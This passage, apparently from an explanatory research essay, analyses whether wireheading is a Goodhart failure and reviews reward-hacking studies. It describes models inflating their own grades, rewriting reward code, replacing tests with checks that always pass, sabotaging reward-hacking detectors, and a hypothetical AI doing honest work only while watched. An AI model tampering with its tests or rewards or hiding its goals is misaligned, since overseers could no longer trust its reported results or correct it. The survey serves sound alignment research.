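*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that even bell-curve scores can lead to this kind of decline. It considers problems where each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one scores higher about 73% of the time. But the very highest scores eventually come from wrong answers. A rough formula for where the best wrong answer catches up is

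N = exp(d² / 2s²),

where d is the difference between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. This gives about 3,000 answers in the example. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, it gives only about 7.

The problem here is that the error depends on whether the answer is right, not that the scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues warn of a similar problem. In their example, the true value V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy U is exact except when V is between −1 and 1, where it has bell-curve errors with a larger spread. The errors average zero at every value of V, yet almost all the options with a very high U have a V between −1 and 1, even though V has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence probably explains why other researchers found that optimising small reward models too hard lowers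 true performance.

Dependence between the error and V can reverse the usual effect of tails, so that a lighter tail lowers the expected V. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors are most likely when V is small. Suppose that no error is below 1 and that the chance of an error above m is 1/m². By their formula, the expected V among options with U above a high threshold m is then also about 1/m², which is 0.0001 for a threshold of 100. If the tail is lighter, so that the chance of an error above m is 1/m³, the expected V falls to about 1/m³, or 0.000001, because a large error is then an even stronger sign that V is small.

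In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of making a proxy reward's tails heavier without changing anything else about the proxy. They trained a small language model on rewards from a proxy reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model not used in training. In some runs, they raised the size of each proxy reward to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. This doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, but at the eighth power a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 while a reward of 1 stays at 1.

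With the usual KL penalty and these heavier tails, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. A penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises the model more for making a rare answer much more likely, kept the two scores closer together. Making the tails heavier didn't change the ranking of answers, so best-of-N selection would have picked the same answers either way. Whether a heavy tail does harm therefore depends on how the optimiser uses the reward values.

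This work explains how a few extreme scores can dominate an optimisation process, as the tampering plan did. But wireheading can happen without a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents the kind of failure they prove, yet Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner has a bounded reward and still uses the delusion box.

### Is it a fifth kind?

Garrabrant later doubted whether his four mechanisms cover wireheading. He and Abram Demski discuss it in MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, part of a series on agents that are part of the world they act on. They start with AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, which people reward by pressing a button when it does something they like. AIXI will use its intelligence to take control of the button. Its designers might replace the button with a box inside the agent. The box might contain a second intelligent agent that works out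 what people would reward and punishes any attempt to change the box. If the first agent wants a high output from the box, it will still try to take control of the box.

Demski and Garrabrant then consider an agent that tries to satisfy human preferences instead of seeking the box's output. If a drug could make people want nothing but more of the drug, the agent might give it to them, because their preferences would then be easier to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked". They leave open whether this is one of the four kinds, a fifth, or something else.

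The four kinds of Goodhart failure seem to be enough to cover the button and the box. The people who operate the button want AIXI to do things they like, and the button is supposed to indicate whether it has. When AIXI takes over the button, it manipulates someone else's metric.

The drug is harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the goal as a fixed rule that assigns a value to every state of the world. In all three forms of causal Goodhart, the intervention breaks the link between the metric and that goal, but the drug changes the rule itself. If V is whatever people want at the time, they want the drug and get it, so there is no gap between U and V and no Goodhart failure. If V is what they wanted before taking the drug, their present wishes are only a proxy for V, and the agent has manipulated that proxy. The first reading is the better case for a fifth kind, but it makes it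 hard to say what has gone wrong.

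## How have alignment researchers drawn the line between the two?

Alignment researchers have never agreed on how to distinguish wireheading from other Goodhart failures. Some treat them as separate problems, while others use models in which the two can't be distinguished.

A cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning. This would cut off the information its reward depends on without breaking or rewiring anything. Researchers classify this test case in several ways.

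### Separate causes of reward hacking

The robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading and lists six sources of it:

- *Partially observed goals*: the agent can check its work only through imperfect senses, so designers reward what it perceives.
- *Complicated systems*: more parts mean more bugs. In Super Mario, for instance, an agent could in principle run arbitrary code from inside the game.
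- *Abstract rewards*: a learned model scores an abstract concept, and may give some inputs absurdly high scores.
- *Goodhart's law*: the objective seems to go with success at the task, but stops doing so when an agent optimises it strongly.
- *Feedback loops*: part of the objective amplifies itself, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type and so makes them more popular.
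- *Environmental embedding*: something physical has to compute the reward, and the agent may be able to reach it. This is the one they say people often call wireheading.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates Goodhart's law with a designer who notices that a robot's success at cleaning an office is normally proportional to the bleach it uses, and who rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then use more than it needs, or pour bleach down the drain. The paper's example of environmental embedding is a program that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts the score.

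The designer who rewarded bleach use chose the wrong quantity, so a better bleach meter wouldn't help. The other designer chose a sensible quantity, the score, but had to rely on a device to count it. Amodei and colleagues conclude that no implementation of an abstract objective can be perfectly faithful, because some sequences of actions physically replace the objective.

Even so, their description of Goodhart's law also fits the sensor, whose count matches the real score until an agent optimises the count hard enough to tamper with it. They also call feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law while giving them a separate entry, so the six entries can overlap. The list is therefore compatible with Armstrong's view that wireheading is one kind of Goodhart failure.

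Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, call an agent that short-circuits its reward signal "a rather extreme instance of Goodhart's law". But they also distinguish *corruption*, where something changes the reward signal, the reward function or the observations, from *misspecification*, where the designers got something wrong at the start.

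One of their scenarios is a clear case of corruption. A program that looks after a computer system detects that one variable in memory matches its reward almost perfectly. It finds that changing this variable can raise its reward far beyond the normal range, and it starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nothing can bring the number down again.

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), which Armstrong later co-wrote, describes Goodhart problems as cases where the connection between a measure and the desired behaviour breaks. It then introduces wireheading with the word "similarly" and describes it as a break in the link between the reward channel and the desired behaviour. A reward channel is a measure, so anything that fits this description of wireheading also fits the description of a Goodhart problem.

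### Two exclusive classes

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) divide the two more strictly in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*. They conjecture that whenever an agent's goals conflict with its designers' goals, the cause is either wireheading or *specification gaming*. In specification gaming, the agent exploits a flaw in the design of the reward function, like the boat that circled a lagoon for points. In wireheading, the agent corrupts its own internal structure to get maximal reward.

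To say what "internal structure" covers, they draw diagrams of what an agent's actions can affect, and find six points it might corrupt:

1. the reward signal, which is the number the agent receives;
2. the reward function, which produces that number;
3. the observation signal, such as the picture from a camera;
4. the observation function, which turns the state of the world into observations;
5. the agent's beliefs about the state of the world;
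6. the rule it uses to update those beliefs.

How an agent gets its reward determines which of these it has a reason to corrupt. If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent gains nothing by faking its observations. If the reward depends on observations, the cleaning robot has a reason to close its eyes. If it depends on beliefs, closing its eyes doesn't help, because not seeing a mess doesn't convince the robot that the mess is gone. But a robot that can edit its own memory could make itself believe that the office is clean.

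Majha and colleagues tested the first four points in simulation, using an approximation of AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner. The agent searched a square grid, 7 to 20 tiles on a side, for a tile that dispensed reward. One blue tile let it wirehead. In one version, stepping on the blue tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely, about nine quadrillion. In the other three, the tile made the reward function give every state the maximum reward, replaced the agent's observations with pictures of reward dispensers, or changed the observation function so that every location looked like a dispenser.

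Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently wireheaded, while weaker planners sometimes missed the opportunity. The article gives no success rates, and the result is hardly surprising, since wireheading earned a reward of nine quadrillion. Majha and colleagues say that wireheading is, almost by definition, the sensible choice for an agent that maximises reward. The test shows that a planner can find the incentives in their diagrams, but it can't show that every misalignment belongs to one of their two classes.

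The platform game CoinRun provides a good counterexample to that conjecture. Agents earn reward for reaching a coin, which is at the right-hand end of the level during training. Franklin and colleagues report that when researchers move the coin, the agents tend to ignore it and run to the right. These agents have learned the wrong goal. They aren't exploiting a flaw in the reward function, because they miss the reward when they run past the coin, and they haven't corrupted any part of themselves. This would count as specification gaming if "specification" included the choice of training levels, but the term would then mean any misalignment that isn't wireheading.

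It is also uncertain which cases count as wireheading. Majha and colleagues say that separating the state of the world from the agent's observations is a difficult modelling choice, and they loosely count anything that directly affects the sensors as observation. The air in a small dome around a barometer would count, but it is unclear how far from the barometer the air stops counting.

They also admit that their formal definition may include some desirable behaviour. The definition compares an agent that can act on its own parts with one that can act only on the outside world, and counts any action on the agent's parts as wireheading. An agent that improved its own observation function, and so saw the world more accurately, would therefore be wireheading. Armstrong's definition excludes this case because it requires that the channel stop measuring the goal.

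### Gaming and tampering

A comment under *Defining AI wireheading* proposes a classification that drops the term "wireheading". Its broadest category is reward hacking, in which the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance. Reward hacking is divided into reward gaming and reward tampering, where the agent modifies the process that computes its reward. The commenter translates Armstrong's wireheading as "tampering with goal measurement".

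Another comment there uses "wireheading" only for a direct change to the reward value. It excludes deliberately acquiring a taste for something, because that changes how experience turns into reward, not the reward itself. Under the tampering scheme, both changes count as tampering.

It is hard to say when an agent has tampered with the process, because legitimate actions modify it too. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera sees, and a user who corrects a robot changes its reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest answer. Users assume, explicitly or not, that certain conditions will hold, and they hope that under those conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. By the paper's definition, an agent tampers with its reward function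 if it influences the function by making one of those conditions fail.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The users want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward at each step:

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area).

The intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the machine starts with them reversed. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects both. Two other squares flip a setting whenever the agent steps on them. The users assume that the agent will not walk around the user or step on those squares.

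Suppose the grid holds one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can get all three into the goal area. Once it has finished pushing, it gets the following reward at every step:

| What the agent does | Reward it observes | Reward the users intended |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both settings to +1, delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

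An agent that maximises observed reward chooses the last row, which is the obvious case of tampering. By the users' standard, this is less bad than the row above, where the agent avoids the user and never changes a setting. Avoiding the user is still tampering, because it prevents a correction the users were counting on.

Now remove the user and the two special squares, and leave a reward function that mistakenly pays for rocks. The agent delivers both rocks and again observes a reward of 2 where the users intended −2. This time it is gaming a bad reward function, because it has broken no assumption about how that function would be corrected. The difference between gaming and tampering here is a fact about what the users expected. Everitt and colleagues (2021) accept this, and say that tampering "cannot be determined in a standard MDP". (An MDP, or *Markov decision process*, is the usual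 mathematical model of reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards.)

They treat tampering with the reward function's inputs separately. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. If it covers the whole view with them and then goes to the goal area, the reward function counts diamonds that aren't there. The agent is tampering with its input if it changes the relationship between the task and the input beyond the range the designers intended. Turning its head is within that range, but closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt presumably isn't.

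The scheme's two categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues say that reward tampering excludes gaming, but they also call one form of tampering, input tampering, a variety of gaming, because the reward function works as written and the agent gives it misleading inputs. The robot with its eyes closed is therefore both tampering and gaming.

Two versions of the work classify another of their examples differently. In this example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. Everitt and Hutter listed this in 2018 as a misspecified observation function, which is the designers' mistake. The 2021 paper, which replaced the 2018 report, lists it under input tampering. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the bug was there from the start but the car had to act to exploit it.

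Gaming is also hard to separate from ordinary ingenuity. DeepMind places a robot that flipped a Lego block to earn its reward on the same spectrum as Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. It says there is no objective way to distinguish between such unexpected solutions. The move counts as brilliant and the flip as cheating because AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, while the robot's designers didn't want it to flip the block.

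### One class for everything

Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring how an agent came to get the wrong reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, define a *corrupt reward MDP*, which is an ordinary MDP with one addition. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward the agent observes:

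observed reward = C(state, true reward).

C leaves the reward unchanged in most states. Their example of an exception is a shower that short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, so that the robot observes a reward of 1 whatever the true reward is. C also describes the circling boat, whose true reward in the lagoon is low, and an agent that hijacks its reward channel. It can cover an agent that cuts a wire if the state includes whether the wire is cut. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) adds side effects and avoiding supervision to the problems such models cover.

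The reason for grouping these cases is that they can all leave an agent in the same predicament. Suppose the house robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes, and consider two possible worlds:

| | True reward in world A | True reward in world B | Observed reward in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In world A the shower gives a false reward, and in world B the cakes do. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds. If it always bakes, it loses nothing in world A, but in world B it falls 0.9 per step short of the best possible. If it always showers, it falls 0.9 short in world A. The best it can do is divide its time equally, which leaves it 0.45 short in both.

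Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of this. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep the observed rewards the same. It applies whether the shower broke the sensor or the designers forgot about showers when they wrote the reward function. An agent that learns only from its rewards can't tell which happened, and labeling the failure wouldn't help it.

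Skalse and colleagues also work with just two reward functions, one true and one a proxy. They call the pair *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no such switch exists, the pair is *unhackable*.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but is worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot either definitely cleans or definitely doesn't clean each room. This proxy leaves out the kitchen, but it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order to the owner.

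This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies:

- clean only the attic, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1;
- always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic nine days out of ten, for an average proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9.

The policy that is much worse for the owner gets the higher proxy score. One can construct such a case by taking two policies with equal proxy scores but different value to the owner (the attic alone, and the attic with the kitchen), then very slightly lowering the proxy score of the better one.

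The main theorem shows that hacking is nearly always possible. If an agent can use any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist, provided the policies don't all lead to the same behaviour.

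A proxy can be hackable under the theorem's definition without ever being hacked. Skalse and colleagues point out that the definition counts policies an agent would never find, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. That policy would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, and its existence is enough to make the pair of rewards hackable.

As with the corrupt reward MDP, hackability depends only on how much of each reward a policy earns, so a robot that skips the kitchen and a robot that paints over its own camera can both be examples.

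### Could a reward function prohibit tampering?

Skalse and colleagues give a reason for leaving out the distinction between gaming and tampering. They say a reward function could in principle prohibit all forms of tampering, if the effects of tampering show up in the state, and they conclude that the distinction is "somewhat imprecise". For example, if designers could have penalised an agent for cutting a wire but didn't, an agent that cuts it is exploiting an omission in the reward function, which counts as gaming.

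The argument works in an MDP, where the reward function is a fixed mathematical rule and the agent always receives the reward the rule assigns. A real agent receives a signal, which can differ from that reward. The earlier agent gets 0.8 a step for honest work and 1 a step after it cuts the wire from its reward function, so over 100 steps it gets 80 for honest work and 100 with the wire cut. If the designers add a penalty of 10 for every step on which the wire is cut, the reward function assigns −1,000 or less over 100 steps with the wire cut. The agent still receives 100, because the penalties could only reach it through that wire.

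A penalty can work if it arrives before the wire is cut. Suppose the function detects the agent touching the wire at the first step and penalises it then. The agent gets 1 on each of the remaining 99 steps, so the penalty must exceed 19 to make honest work the better choice. Over 1,000 steps, it must exceed 199. The penalty must outweigh everything the agent could gain afterwards, and the function must detect every route to the wire in time. Ordinary bad behaviour is easier to prohibit in one respect, because the function is still connected after the agent misbehaves and can penalise it again.

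Gaming and tampering do differ, and an MDP with a fixed reward function leaves that difference out. But Skalse and colleagues are right that someone has to specify it. In the rocks and diamonds example, an observer told only the rules of the grid could describe the two settings as part of the state, and stepping on their squares as a legal move that raises the score. The settings count as a reward function, and changing them as tampering, only because Everitt and colleagues (2021) say what the squares represent and what the users assumed. Where users never worked out their assumptions, as is common outside grid examples, the line between gaming and tampering is imprecise.

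None of this undermines Armstrong's claim. Even if tampering were a special case of gaming, an agent that tampered instead of doing its task would still have pursued a proxy at the expense of the goal.

### A goal about the agent's own workings

All these schemes classify what an agent does or the reward it gets. Armstrong added his claim to *Defining AI wireheading* in response to a comment by a reader who instead classified what an agent wants. The comment is about *mesa-optimisers*, trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal they learned in training.

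An AI trained to raise air pressure might learn to want high pressure near barometers. It could then put them all in one pressurised dome, or destroy all but one and drop the last into the core of Jupiter. Or it might learn to want a high number on a particular counter in its own chip. The commenter calls it wireheading when the learned goal is "something to do with the agents own workings". The counter clearly fits this definition, but the barometer case is doubtful because barometers are not part of the AI. Armstrong considered both cases equally clear examples of wireheading. The commenter accepts that some cases are borderline and considers them a question of terminology.

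Looking at goals can distinguish agents that behave identically. An AI that wants to make paperclips might overwrite its reward counter only to stop further training from changing that goal. It would have tampered with its reward, but its goal would still be to make paperclips. Another AI might have a wirehead's goal, wanting only a high counter, yet do honest work for years because its engineers are watching. Applying the commenter's definition therefore requires knowing what a system wants, which its behaviour may not reveal.

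The view also leaves out much of the early theory. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner and AIXI seek reward because their designers built them to, rather than because they learned a goal in training. The commenter allows for an agent with a built-in goal about its own circuits, but only as an exception.

The robot with its eyes closed shows how far apart the schemes are:

| Scheme | What decides the case | The robot that closes its eyes |
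|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues: several sources of reward hacking | What made the reward exploitable | A partially observed goal, listed apart from both Goodhart's law and wireheading |
| Majha and colleagues: two exclusive classes | Whether the agent corrupts its own parts | Wireheading, through the observation signal |
| Everitt and colleagues (2021): gaming and tampering | Whether the agent breaks the designers' assumptions about the reward process | Input tampering, which is also a kind of gaming |
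| Everitt and colleagues (2017) and Skalse and colleagues: one class | Whether the agent's reward and the true reward come apart | A corrupt reward, or reward hacking |
| The comment on learned goals | What the agent wants | Unclear without knowing why it closed its eyes |

### How recent papers use the words

The terms are still unsettled. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, from November 2025, treats wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which an agent tampers with the observation channel. But it also describes reward hacking as exploiting a reward function that correctly measures what its designers built it to measure. Tampering with the measurement doesn't fit that description, so wireheading can't be a subset of reward hacking in that sense. The passage makes sense only if "reward hacking" has both a broad meaning that includes tampering and a narrow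 one that is the same as gaming. The paper separates tampering from gaming on the grounds that they will probably need different solutions.

Readers of *Clarifying wireheading terminology* disagreed in a similar way. The post lists several things that people call wireheading, starting with specification gaming. One commenter had never heard specification gaming called wireheading, and another would group every entry except specification gaming as wireheading in general.

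Philosophers have begun to use the same vocabulary. Neth's forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization* introduces Goodhart's law as a term from economics, and reward hacking and wireheading as two worries from machine learning. Neth adopts the term *proxy failure* for the general phenomenon in which maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

Neth's model describes the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty, that compete for limited resources. True utility depends on all the features that matter, and the proxy on only some. In one example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, the proxy is happiness alone, and the resource limit is

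2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20.

The best possible world has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a true utility of 6.64. Maximising the proxy gives about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, true utility has fallen from 6 to 4.25, which is a proxy failure. If it started with 2 of each, true utility has risen from 4 to 4.25, though still far below the best possible.

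Neth bases this on a general result from earlier work, that maximising the proxy pushes every feature it leaves out to the lowest possible level. Neth notes that the result also covers proxies that merely correlate with what people care about, and a sensor reading is such a proxy. Suppose the only feature in the proxy is a cleaning robot's dirt-sensor reading, adjusted so that higher means cleaner. The office's actual cleanliness is then left out. If keeping the office clean takes any resources that could go into raising the reading, a robot that maximises the reading will let the office get as dirty as possible. But if the office was already that dirty when the robot arrived, then by Neth's measures its owners have lost nothing compared with where they started, though they are worse off than if the robot had actually cleaned.

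## What do experiments with language models show?

Language models often exploit flaws in their scores, and some also change whatever produces the score. In most of the experiments, the score goes up without the work improving. It is less certain whether practice at gaming a score leads a model to tamper with it, or whether a model that tampers is trying to get a high score.

### Letting a model mark its own work

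In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ting let language models set their own rewards. The setup is plausible, since developers already have models criticise their own answers as part of training.

Africa and Ting expect wireheading when the agent can influence the measurement channel, can keep doing so round after round, and earns more reward that way than from honest work for a sustained period. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, a false report always earns 1, and honest work never earns more than 0.8. The agent then gives up at least 0.2 at each honest step. Being patient doesn't make honest work the better choice, because the false report will still be available at the next step.

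To test this, they trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. For summaries, "accuracy" means ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three set-ups:

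| Set-up | Does the model grade its answer? | What sets the reward | How far grades exceed accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An outside score | No grades |
| Honest | Yes | An outside score | About 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | About 0.92 |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so the only difference between them is whether the grade becomes the reward.

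In Selfgrade, Llama's reward for summaries soon reached about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. The Selfgrade result fits Armstrong's definition of wireheading well, because the grade is a narrow channel meant to measure the summary's quality, and it stopped doing so once the model could gain reward through it. It is also a Goodhart failure, because the reward was very high while the summaries were only about a quarter as accurate as in Control.

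Models in the Honest set-up overrated their summaries by about 0.55 with nothing to gain from it, so control over the reward explains only the remaining 0.37 or so of the grade inflation. Part of the 0.55 may come from a difference in scale between the models' grades and ROUGE scores. A good summary can share few words with the reference, so a grade of 0.75 may accurately reflect its quality even if its ROUGE score is lower. On sentiment and arithmetic, where the right answer is clear, the Honest models hardly inflated their grades.

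Mistral got about 75% of its arithmetic right in Selfgrade while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting conclude that a model can wirehead and learn the task at the same time, and suggest that capable models may treat the two as sources of reward that add up. The result shows a model doing both, but it can't show that the rewards add up, because Selfgrade doesn't reward right answers. Mistral may have kept its arithmetic ability because nothing in training worked against it.

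A grade of 1 for work that is right three times in four overstates its accuracy by 0.25, so this is still a Goodhart failure, though much milder than Llama's. Metoyer's seven agents are different because they tampered and still completed their task.

### Does practice at gaming lead to tampering?

Africa and Ting connected the grade to the reward themselves, so their models didn't have to find the connection. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tests whether a model that learns small forms of cheating will go on to tamper with its own reward code.

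"Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (Denison et al., 2024) trained models on a curriculum of tasks that rewarded cheating. The early tasks rewarded a model for flattery and for agreeing with the user's politics. A later one rewarded it for editing a checklist to hide unfinished work. The final task, which the model had never trained on, let it edit the code that calculated its reward. The model rewrote that code in a small fraction of 1% of about 33,000 trials.

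*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments, calls this finding striking because nobody had trained the models to rewrite their rewards. It adds that retraining them not to game the tasks didn't eliminate the behaviour, and neither did training them to be harmless. But it warns that such an artificial curriculum may not arise naturally.

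The step from gaming to tampering is also smaller than it sounds, because a model that edits a checklist to make its work look finished is already changing a record that people use to judge that work. By the end of the curriculum, the model had moved from this kind of tampering to a more direct kind, rewriting code, rather than going there straight from flattery.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on more realistic tasks, taken from real training at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. One cheat altered the testing software so that it reported every test as passed, which is plainly tampering. Another ended the test program early with a code that signals success, which is harder to classify because it stops the tests from running but leaves them unchanged.

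As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs. The sabotage attacked a measurement channel, but it wasn't wireheading in the usual sense, because it didn't get the model a higher reward.

Models can also start tampering without any lessons in cheating. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests, but never suggested that they do so. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Training went through three phases:

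1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but usually failed anyway, because they wrote real checks that their own programs couldn't pass.
2. For the next fifteen steps or so, they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with lines that printed a message and always passed.

The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A correct program and a fake test earn the same 3 points, so training favours whichever works more often. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never reached the third phase, but the other model, Llama-3.2-3B, solved fewer of them and went back to rewriting tests.

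The rewrites in the first phase may not have been attempts to cheat, since programmers often write tests to go with their code. Those in the third phase are clearly wireheading with a Goodhart failure, because the models got full marks for programs that didn't work. Wu and Tang designed the experiment as a stress test and note that developers can usually deny a model access to its tests. But the experiment shows that a model can tamper with its tests without earlier practice at gaming. It may be enough that the model has access to the tests and seldom earns reward honestly.

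A real training run at OpenAI followed a less clear-cut version of this pattern. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a run that contributed to an internal research model increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected system settings, and probed the limits of their tools, and training then reinforced this behaviour. Searching for evaluation code is not itself tampering, but an agent that finds it has more opportunity to tamper.

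### Does the model have to want reward?

The results so far show what behavior training produced, but not what the models were trying to achieve. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people too readily assume a trained agent wants reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. In Turner's account, each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do that, such as noticing rubbish and reaching for it. Even if the robot later works out that the button produces its reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish rather than about the button. If it cares about tidying up, it may even have a reason not to seize the button, since it can predict that rewarding itself for pressing the button would make it care about pressing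 the button instead.

An obvious reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects will do as well as one that wants reward. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet most people want many other things more. Turner concluded that wireheading was "never a high-probability problem for RL-trained agents" unless there was a specific reason for thoughts about reward to take hold. (RL is reinforcement learning.)

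Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. In Selfgrade, models could get high reward despite doing bad work, but they never had to choose between that and doing good work for no reward. The models that rewrote their tests didn't face that choice either.

A high reward and a gap between reward and real performance are both weak evidence of an agent's goals. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of small grid games without describing the game's goal or rewards. In one game, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' version with the sprinkler, an agent could make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a true reward of 3.41. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.01 on both, so it did more watering than GPT-5-mini despite its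 lower observed reward.

In a boat-racing game, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off the same reward tile instead of going round the track. It averaged 9.43 in observed reward, while a model that did proper laps averaged 24.07. So although its behavior resembles that of the boat that circled a lagoon for points, GPT-5-mini was either not pursuing reward or pursuing it badly.

A model's mistake can also look like good behaviour. One model scored well on a test of whether it would let itself be switched off, because it misidentified the tile that could shut it down as something to collect. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the observed reward. The observed reward rose, but the true reward didn't improve and sometimes fell. The training was definitely optimising the observed reward in these runs, whereas in the earlier ones it wasn't clear that anything was.

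One part of Turner's argument is weaker for language models than for a robot that starts from nothing. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about tests, graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about them. Turner notes in his essay that he had not yet analysed this case. He recommends keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, but Wu and Tang's models had access to their tests from the first step.

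### Which optimisation does the Goodhart claim need?

Training can optimise a score by strengthening whatever scored well, and the trained model can optimise it by choosing actions because it expects them to score well. Turner's objection concerns only optimisation by the model. Armstrong's claim that all wireheading is a Goodhart failure requires only that at least one of the two optimises the score.

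In another of Wu and Tang's tests, training clearly did the optimising. They limited how many correct programs could count towards each training update, trying limits from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, the models went back to faking their tests sooner. The limit only reduced how much training strengthened honest solutions, and gave the models no new information or abilities.

Wu and Tang also looked for signs of what the models represented internally. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one idea, such as taking a shortcut, and averaged the differences in the model's internal activity to get a pattern for that idea. Then they measured how strongly the pattern appeared as the model worked on a programming problem. When they compared an answer that faked the tests with one that didn't, the shortcut pattern was stronger in the fake about 97% of the time. Patterns for deception and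 for knowing about an evaluator tracked the cheating less closely.

This suggests that the models treated faking a test more as an easy way out than as a way to fool a grader. The evidence is indirect, because the pattern for "evaluator" may just have measured its concept less accurately. But even if the models never thought about reward, these were Goodhart failures, because training pushed up the test results until they no longer depended on whether the programs worked.

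In the repaired version of Armstrong's argument, the agent manipulates the channel in pursuit of a high output. The argument should therefore also cover an agent that manipulates the channel because training selected that behaviour for its high output. This still excludes the vandal who scrambles barometers for fun, because his behaviour wasn't selected for producing high readings.

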